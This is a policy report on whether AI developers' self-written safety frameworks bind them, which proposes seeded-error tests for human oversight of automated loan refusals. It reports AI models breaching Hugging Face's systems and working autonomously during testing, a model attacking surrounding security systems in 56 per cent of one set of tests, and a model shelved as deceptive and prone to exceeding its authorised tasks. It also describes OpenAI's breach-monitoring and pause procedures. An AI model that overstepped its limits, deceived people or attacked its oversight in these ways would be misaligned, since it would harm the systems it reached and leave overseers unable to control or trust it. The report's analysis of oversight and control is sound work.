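OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that during an internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident started an argument about "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards.

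Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) reports that Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network all suggested that the models might have crossed this line. Johnston thought a plain reading favoured that view, but admitted that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the incident might not have involved the most severe kinds of flaw. That objection applies to only one of the two descriptions. To reject the other, OpenAI would have had to argue that the attack was not new, the target was not well defended, or the models had received more than a general goal.

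Johnston also returned to the February dispute. OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident had reportedly worked independently for days, so he asked where the safeguards were now.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model was Critical. It promised a technical report and said it would review the completed findings with its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group under the framework. The report, published on 26 August, found that the company had missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

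It did not settle the argument about the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had already stated on 7 August that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were High rather than Critical. On 1 September the company called another model, Astra, "the first model we are designating at this level". OpenAI had therefore not designated either of the July models Critical, though it did deactivate the prototype and restrict researchers' access to it. The framework gave critics who disagreed with the rating no way to appeal.

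### What the Critical rating changed

The framework had more effect on Astra, which OpenAI says was not involved in the July breach. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training of the company's latest models. The largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

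Work on Astra did not stop entirely, and the framework's wording leaves unclear whether it should have. Read literally, the promise to halt development lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the necessary standards. A company could meet that condition by writing a document. A stricter passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while a Critical model is still under development.

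Besides writing standards, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and introduced monitoring that used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. When a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are "expected to" pause the activity. This is more useful than "maintain appropriate oversight" because the work is supposed to stop if nobody can settle the question in time.

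On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating but concluded that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. In one set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. Outsiders can examine this result more easily than a statement that risks are "acceptable", but OpenAI designed the test and decided what result was good enough.

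The company also said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of the changes it described would make the policy stricter, but the same freedom to revise it would let the company relax it later. Who would apply the policy was also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

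### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a fairly clear commitment to pause if a model reached a specified level of capability and the company could not provide the matching safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in version 3.0 of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous capability could force Anthropic to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

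Karnofsky's explanation is a serious objection to strict self-written rules. If the company that would suffer from a pause also decides whether the trigger has been met, a harsher consequence gives it a stronger reason to find that it hasn't. Removing the pause reduces the temptation to understate a model's abilities, but it also removes the main consequence the assessment was supposed to have. Another solution would have been to keep the pause and let someone else decide whether a model had met the trigger.

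SB 53 did not prevent the change. The commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not in the framework it had written to comply with the law. A developer can also change its binding framework, but if the change is material, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A numerical threshold doesn't bind a developer that can decide when it applies. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

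### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company's own standards can sometimes constrain it. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

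OpenAI gave up a planned product launch rather than interpret its own policy in a way that let it release the model, which suggests that a self-written policy can be more than paperwork. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month.

The decision doesn't show that the written policy stopped the release. OpenAI had just been through an embarrassing security incident, and customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for those reasons even without the policy.

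Still, the contrast with February suggests why some internal standards work better than others. OpenAI had no reliable test for long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so the outcome depended largely on how people read the framework and judged the model. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it had alignment tests, and the model did not pass them. Managers find it harder to explain away a bad result than to choose the more convenient of two readings of the framework. They could still have lowered the pass mark, and no outsider could have stopped them.

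### Limiting the power to rewrite a duty

The simplest protection is to lock the policy's wording. A contract that has to refer to one party's policy can attach a copy and provide that later changes count only if they are stricter or both parties agree to them. That would have made the date in OpenAI's Pentagon contract much more useful. A law can't sensibly freeze a safety framework for years, because the risks and the available tests keep changing. But it could require a developer to assess each model under the version in force when training began, unless a newer version is stricter.

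This would not have resolved the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because the disputed wording had not changed. OpenAI explained what it had meant in the document that accompanied the release. Advance notice would have helped more. A rule could require developers to publish any change or clarification 30 days before relying on it, with the old and new wording side by side. Under SB 53, the 30 days start after the change, so a developer can change its framework, release a model under the new text, and then publish the explanation. An advance notice rule would also need an exception for urgent changes that make the safeguards stricter.

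Notice lets people object, but someone also has to be able to overrule the developer. A law could let a developer ask a regulator what an unclear provision means, and require the developer to follow the stricter reading until the regulator answers. In February, that rule would have required OpenAI to put the misalignment safeguards in place before arguing about autonomy. In July, an outside panel could have decided whether the prototype was Critical. The regulator would need staff who understand the models and can answer quickly, because a slow reply could delay a harmless product for months.

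Outside interpretation would also reduce the pressure that Karnofsky described, because the people deciding whether to trigger a pause would not work for the company that had to pause. They would need access to the model and the test results. For the July incident, OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings and the terms of their work. Such assessments are valuable, but they are different from ruling on whether a developer followed its policy.

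Illinois's annual audits may do more to expose broken promises, since an auditor can examine records the public never sees. But they may come too late for a model released eleven months earlier. If the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a weak framework will pass. Gallagher makes this point about Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which she thinks the company designed to be easy to satisfy.

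OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards. Writing out the argument that a run is safe could reveal gaps in it. But unless someone outside the company can reject the argument, a developer could meet the requirement by writing a long document that its own managers approve.

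Financial auditing partly solves this problem. Auditors check a public company's accounts against rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent body overseen by a federal regulator. Companies still exploit those rules, as one would expect from McBarnet's research on creative compliance, but they can't rewrite them before an audit.

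## How can a clause be written so that documents alone do not satisfy it?

Documents alone can't satisfy a clause if compliance depends on how well the reviewers do their job. Somebody then has to measure their performance, which is difficult when serious errors are rare. Airports and nuclear power stations have dealt with this problem for decades. A screener may never see a real bomb and a reactor operator may never face a serious accident, so both industries stage false emergencies and record how staff respond.

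### False bombs in real luggage

Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. It does this to 1 to 4 per cent of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software inserted it. The system records whether the screener detected each inserted image. After a detection, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

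The European Commission's aviation security regulation (2015) set legal requirements for TIP. As adopted, it requires that "no indication shall be given to the screener" that a false threat is coming or has appeared until the system displays the result. Screeners must log in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. A public authority must regularly check that the false threats are realistic and that airports have configured the system correctly.

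The regulation also requires screeners to pass a standardised image test before they start work and at least every three years afterwards. Those who do not requalify within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose the right to do the job. A low TIP score also has consequences. At many airports, EU rules require a screener below the minimum to retrain and pass an image test before resuming work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

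American law has a similar ban for covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a working checkpoint. Under the U.S. Code, a screener who fails such a test may not perform that function again until they have "successfully completed the remedial training". Because completing a course ends the ban, a certificate of attendance might be enough unless the course includes another test.

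TIP scores predict how well screeners find real items. Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners at a European airport and compared them with nearly 1,200 covert tests. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than their TIP scores. A screener who catches 90 per cent of false threats will therefore probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

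Reliable scores also require many false threats. The researchers measured reliability on a scale from 0, where differences between screeners' scores are pure chance, to 1, where they are entirely real. About 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average score stayed below 90 per cent. For decisions that affect someone's job, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching that took 214 false threats per screener on average, and 324 by the end of the four years, because so many screeners scored near the maximum that their scores hardly differed.

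A testing programme can also stop without anyone reacting. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly 14 per cent of American airports had submitted no TIP data in 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, said it had switched TIP off on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible. Some older machines could not send their results automatically, and nobody had sent them by hand. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported.

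GAO also found a case of paper compliance. Officials at nine airports said that screeners learned about some new procedures from "read and sign" binders, where they signed a statement that they had read them. Screeners said this did not ensure that they knew how to carry out the procedures.

### Practising for a reactor accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests whether reactor operators can do the right thing in an emergency that everyone has already noticed, whereas baggage screeners have to notice a threat during routine work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, every licensed operator must complete a requalification programme lasting no more than two years, and pass a written examination and an annual operating test. In the operating test, they must demonstrate "the ability to perform the actions necessary" for a range of tasks.

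The standard programme for power reactor operators includes yearly practice in handling a loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater. They can practise on a simulator if it behaves like their own plant. They must also work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who don't need 40 hours of supervised work before they can resume their duties. An AI oversight officer who last opened the system a year ago would not meet an equivalent requirement.

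The plant can write and mark its own requalification tests, which creates the same conflict of interest as a safety framework that a developer writes for itself. Operators once had to pass an examination given by the Commission during each six-year licence. In 1993 the Commission proposed to drop this requirement and have plants submit their tests 30 days in advance (Federal Register, 1994). The current rule requires plants to submit tests on request. But the Commission must approve the programme, and it can give its own examination instead of accepting the plant's certificate. The plant must also keep copies of the written examinations, each operator's answers and the operating test results, so an inspector can see what an operator got wrong.

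### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, describes ways regulators could test the oversight of AI, from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has received training, has heard about automation bias, and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and corrected them properly.

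Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but a company can complete one without showing that its oversight works. Adding items does not solve this, because the list of possible requirements about skills, working hours and screens is endless. Experiments provide direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they need people who know how to design them, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank. The company would also have to decide whether to repeat the experiment after each software update or staff change.

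Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the results are unclear. This would save money, but companies that are good at paperwork would rarely have unclear results, so they would rarely be tested. It would be safer to choose the method based on what is being checked. A checklist is enough to establish that a stop button exists or that a reviewer has permission to reverse a decision, but finding out whether reviewers notice mistakes always requires a test.

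### Redrafting the lender's clause

The invented clause at the beginning of this report was "The operator shall ensure appropriate human oversight of the system where practicable," and it applied to a lender with 4,000 loan applications a day and two analysts. The version below is written for a case where the system recommends refusing 1,000 of those applications, and it starts by naming the duty-holder.

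> Example Bank plc ("the Lender") must comply with this clause whenever the scoring software recommends refusing a loan.

The bank can no longer argue that the "operator" is the vendor or a junior employee. It also can't avoid the clause by calling the software a decision-support tool, because any recommendation to refuse triggers it. A statute can't name every bank, but it could bind "the company that would lend the money". The bank remains responsible even when the vendor causes the problem, so it will probably want compensation terms in the vendor's contract, and the vendor may charge more for them.

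The bank then needs something definite to do.

> Before the Lender sends a refusal, a person employed by the Lender as a loan officer must read the applicant's file and decide whether the refusal is correct.

Appointing a head of oversight would not satisfy this sentence, and neither would having a second AI model check the first. Complying with it would make refusals slower. The sentence also doesn't cover the 3,000 approvals, some of which will go to people who can't afford the loan. Covering them would roughly quadruple the work, so a drafter worried about unaffordable lending might require officers to read a sample of the approvals.

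The officer needs enough time and information to make the decision.

> The Lender must show the officer the complete application, anything the applicant has added, and the main reasons for the software's recommendation. It must not assign an officer more than 100 refusals in a working day.

An officer who reviews 100 refusals in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each. A daily limit is harder to evade than a minimum viewing time, which an officer could meet by opening fifty files at once. Research on baggage screeners supports limiting the pace of work. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, had 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate held steady at low and average workloads, but when bags arrived quickly, they sped up and missed more threats as the session went on.

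This is the most expensive change. The bank needs ten officers for 1,000 refusals a day and has two. If each of the other eight costs £50,000 a year, the bank will spend an extra £400,000 a year, or £1.60 per refusal over 250 working days. The limit still doesn't guarantee careful reading, because an officer could skim 100 files in a morning.

An officer who finds a mistake also needs the power to correct it.

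> The officer may reverse the refusal without anyone's permission. Reversing it must take no more steps than confirming it. The Lender must not set targets for how often officers agree or disagree with the software.

A manager can no longer discourage corrections by requiring a form and a second signature for each one. Some officers will reverse good refusals, and the bank will lose money on those loans. It can discipline or retrain those officers, but it should base that on evidence that their decisions were wrong rather than on how often they disagreed with the software.

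Ten officers could follow all the rules described so far and still miss most errors. The seeded-error test is meant to detect that.

> Every quarter, a tester chosen and supervised by the Regulator must place 20 wrongful refusals and 20 correct refusals among each officer's ordinary cases, with no sign that they are tests. To pass, the officer must reverse at least 18 of the wrongful refusals and no more than two of the correct ones.

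The tester could take old applications that the bank had rightly approved and introduce a specific fault, such as making the software treat an annual salary as a monthly one while leaving the payslip in the file. No applicant would receive a letter about a test case. The test needs the correct refusals too, because otherwise an officer who reversed every refusal would get a perfect score. The type of TIP that Buser and colleagues studied has this weakness, since it records missed threats but not false alarms.

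Forty cases a quarter, at just under five minutes each, take an officer a little over three hours. The bank must also pay for the tester. It should preferably do so through a fee to the regulator, because a tester who depends on the bank for future work has a reason to choose easy cases.

Someone outside the bank also has to be able to check the results.

> The Lender must keep for three years every test case, the officer's answer and the time spent on it. The Regulator's inspectors may examine these records, watch officers at work, and run their own tests without notice.

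An inspector could use these records to find that all 20 wrongful refusals contained the same obvious mistake, which a summary reporting "100 per cent passed" would hide. The records contain financial information about real people, so the tester would have to remove identifying details. Officers may reasonably object to having their work timed, so the clause could forbid the bank to use the timings for anything else.

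The last addition sets the consequence of failing.

> An officer who has not passed the most recent test must not review refusals. The Lender must not use the software to recommend refusals unless the Lender has enough qualified officers to stay within the daily limit.

If only eight officers have passed, the bank can process 800 refusals a day with the software. The sentence also covers missing data, because an officer who never took the test has not passed it. If a similar rule had covered the American airports, switching off TIP would have stopped people from working instead of leaving a gap in a database. The Senate bill that would bar uncertified autonomous weapons from service works the same way.

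A ban can harm applicants as well as the bank. If several officers fail in the same week, decisions will be late, and some applicants will lose a house or a car while they wait. The bank could avoid this by training spare officers, which costs money, or by having staff decide cases without the software's recommendation. The second option needs a safeguard, because nobody will have tested those staff either.

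In a dispute, the bank should also have to prove that it complied, or it could benefit from losing its own records.

### What a score of 18 out of 20 proves

A short test sometimes passes a weak reviewer and fails a good one. Suppose a reviewer catches each wrongful refusal with probability *p*, and catching one has no effect on catching another. The probability of catching exactly *k* out of 20 is:

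C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 errors the reviewer catches. The chance of passing is the sum of the results for *k* = 18, 19 and 20. For a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of errors, these are 18.9, 37.7 and 35.8 per cent, which add up to about 92 per cent.

| Errors the reviewer really catches | Passes one test (18 of 20) | Passes at least one of three tests | Passes a longer test (90 of 100) |
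|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 90% | 68% | 97% | 58% |
| 80% | 21% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.06% | Almost never |

The test is very good at finding reviewers who approve almost everything, but much worse at separating a reviewer who catches 80 per cent from one who catches 95 per cent. Retakes make this worse. If a clause allowed three attempts, the weaker reviewer would pass half the time. The US airport agency's annual skills test had a related problem. According to GAO, pass rates improved after the agency changed the practical tests in 2015 to allow screeners up to two practice runs before an attempt counted.

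Good reviewers would also fail fairly often. Suppose all ten officers catch 95 per cent of wrongful refusals and wrongly reverse 5 per cent of correct ones. An officer then has a 92 per cent chance of meeting each condition and about an 85 per cent chance of meeting both, so on average one or two of the ten would fail each quarter by chance. Allowing one immediate retest with new cases would let about 98 per cent of such officers pass, but it would also let through about a third of officers who catch only 80 per cent of wrongful refusals and still wrongly reverse 5 per cent of correct ones.

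The bank could avoid much of this by using the quarterly test to find officers who need help, and combining a year's results before dismissing anyone. Twenty-five wrongful refusals a quarter would add up to 100 a year, roughly the number that gave a reliability of 0.7 at the airport, though loan files may need more or fewer.

The pass mark of 18 is strict by airport standards. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88 per cent of TIP images on average. A loan officer with the same detection rate would pass this test only 56 per cent of the time. Before setting the mark, a drafter should therefore try the test on capable officers and give them plenty of time. If they can't reach the mark, either it is too high or the task is too hard for people to do reliably.

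All these figures depend on the errors being independent. If all 20 wrongful refusals contained a misread salary, an officer who knew to check the salary would catch all of them and one who didn't would catch none. The test would show only whether the officer checks salaries, so the tester needs to vary the mistakes.

### Teaching to the test

Volkswagen showed how a company can pass a demanding test without meeting its purpose. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on in the laboratory and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Engineers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust fumes during ordinary driving.

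A lender could build something similar into its review screen. The clause forbids any sign that a case is a test, but a sign can appear by accident. If test files had an unusual reference number or no record of telephone calls, officers could learn to read those files carefully and skim the rest. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images and found that 34 per cent had a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario. Some bombs seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, which is an unrealistic place for a terrorist to hide one.

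These flaws help screeners slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners. False threats that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the share of false threats that screeners missed at the airport would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. A test with imperfect cases can therefore still be useful if somebody checks how imperfect the cases are.

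The best protection is to compare the scores with a measure the bank doesn't control. An inspector could have people submit sound applications as ordinary customers, or reread 200 real refusals from the previous month. If officers catch 95 per cent of the planted errors but only 40 per cent of the errors in real cases, the planted ones are too easy or too recognisable. The tester should also regularly replace the cases that nearly everyone catches.

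Such checks can also reveal problems unrelated to the reviewers. A U.S. House committee heard that the inspector general's covert airport tests in September 2015 had found failures in technology and procedures as well as human error. Similarly, a loan officer may read every file perfectly while another program sends out refusals before the officer finishes.

### The cost to small firms

A large bank can spread the cost of a test over far more decisions than a credit union can. If preparing and running the tests costs £30,000 a year, that is 12p per refusal for a bank with 250,000 refusals and £15 per refusal for a credit union with 2,000. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that uncertainty about what the law requires may keep small businesses from using AI at all, and an expensive test could do the same even if the law were clear.

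Small firms could share the cost. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the library of fictional threat images approved for screening equipment at UK airports, so each airport doesn't have to create its own. A financial regulator could keep a similar library of test applications. The American reactor rules also let a plant use a Commission-approved requalification programme run by someone else.

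A shared library of test cases will eventually leak if hundreds of lenders use it. The regulator could still sell small firms a fixed number of tests a year at a low price, and write new cases for larger firms. A credit union can avoid the tests altogether by having its staff decide applications without a software recommendation, as many small lenders have always done.

Exempting small firms completely would be a mistake. Someone refused a loan by a credit union loses as much as someone refused by a bank, and a large lender could route its refusals through a small subsidiary.

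### Numbers that go out of date

The redraft contains at least five numbers that may turn out to be wrong. The 20-minute limit on continuous screening in European airport rules may be wrong too. Buser and colleagues say it did not come from research on X-ray images. It seems to have come from older experiments in which people watched for simple signals. After their own study, Buser and colleagues suggested that regulators consider allowing 30 or 40 minutes.

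Fixed deadlines can also cause problems. The aviation security regulation gave airports until 1 October 2025 to upgrade the software in some explosives detectors. The European Commission had to postpone the deadline by at least a year because laboratories had not finished testing the new software.

A drafter can keep the duties in the main clause and put the numbers in a schedule that the regulator reviews every two years. Officers may be able to handle 150 refusals a day if the software improves and explains its reasons more clearly. The lender must not be able to change the schedule itself, or it could change its own duty, as AI developers can change their safety frameworks. The lender also needs to know which version applies. For new reactor operators, the Code of Federal Regulations specifies the examination criteria in effect six months before the test.

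The redraft's duty to read the file and right to reverse a refusal should last much longer, because they contain no figures and don't depend on how the software works. Seeded errors should also remain useful as long as the tester keeps the cases current, because they measure what officers catch, whatever method the officers use.

### When nobody can judge the output

The tester has to know the right answer to every test case. That is easy when the software has misread a salary, but much harder when an applicant is borderline and two experienced officers would disagree. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy at the same time, so people may not agree on what counts as an error. The redraft therefore tests only whether officers catch clear mistakes. Finding out whether the bank's lending policy is fair needs a separate analysis of who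 gets loans.

Reviewers of some systems can't recognise even a serious mistake. An AI agent might rewrite 50,000 lines of a company's software overnight, or design a chemical process that no one in the company understands. If capable reviewers fail the seeded-error test no matter how much time they have, longer reviews and better training won't help. The redraft's final sentence would then require the company to stop using the system.

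Limiting what the system can do may be a better solution than requiring a review that doesn't work. A clause for an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers might read:

> The system must not pay more than £500 at a time or £5,000 in a day. It must not add a new payee or change its own permissions. The company's bank must enforce the payment limits independently of the system.

Nobody has to understand why the agent made a payment. It can't pay out more than £5,000 in a day, however badly it goes wrong. An inspector can test the limit on single payments by telling the agent to pay £501 and seeing whether the bank blocks it. The bank has to enforce the limit because an instruction inside the agent's own software might fail along with the agent. Reactor rules use limits too. An operator's licence covers only one plant and the controls specified in the licence.

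California's SB 1120 lets software help with insurance claims but not deny care on medical grounds. A lender could similarly let software approve loans but not recommend refusals. This kind of limit works well when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other and a person can make the more dangerous decision without the software.

Even with a limit, the agent could waste £5,000 every day for a year, more than £1.8 million in total, without breaking the clause. A payment limit also doesn't prevent harmful medical advice or a leaked file. The company will want to raise the limit as soon as the agent seems reliable, and if it can do so alone, the clause will soon allow almost anything. An outside body should have to approve each increase, based on how the agent performed under the previous limit.

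Low limits also make a system less useful. A company that bought an agent to manage £2 million of payments a day would gain little if the agent could spend only £5,000. That may be a reason to raise the limit gradually, but if nobody can tell whether the larger payments are right, the company also has reason not to use the agent for them yet.

### What to ask of a developer and a deployer

The redraft binds the lender, which uses the software, but the lender can't carry out all of it alone. It may be unable to insert hidden test cases into a vendor's system. The American airports had this problem when their new X-ray machines could not run TIP. A drafter should therefore give matching duties to the company that builds the system.

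| Part of the redraft | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Required act | Hold each refusal until an officer records a decision | Have an officer read the file |
| Time and information | Display the file and the software's reasons together | Employ enough officers |
| Authority | Make reversing as easy as confirming | Let officers reverse refusals without permission |
| Seeded-error test | Let an outside tester insert hidden cases, and test typical users before sale | Let the tester assess its own officers |
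| Records | Log what appeared on the officer's screen | Keep the answers and admit inspectors |
| Ban | Do not sell the product until typical users pass | Do not use it without enough qualified officers |
| Limits on the system | Build controls that the system cannot change | Set them for its own business |

Testing before sale helps separate the developer's mistakes from the lender's. If typical users passed the test with the product but the lender's officers fail, the cause is probably the lender's staffing or training. If hardly anyone could pass, the developer should have to redesign the screen or narrow the tasks it sells the product for. The developer must run this test with ordinary loan officers at a realistic pace, because its own engineers would know where to look.

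A company that builds an advanced AI model and uses it internally has both sets of duties. It could test its staff as airports and reactors do. At OpenAI, for example, the test could cover the 30-minute limit for ruling out a security breach. An outside tester could plant 20 realistic false breaches over a year, without telling the people on duty, and count how often they paused the work within 30 minutes.
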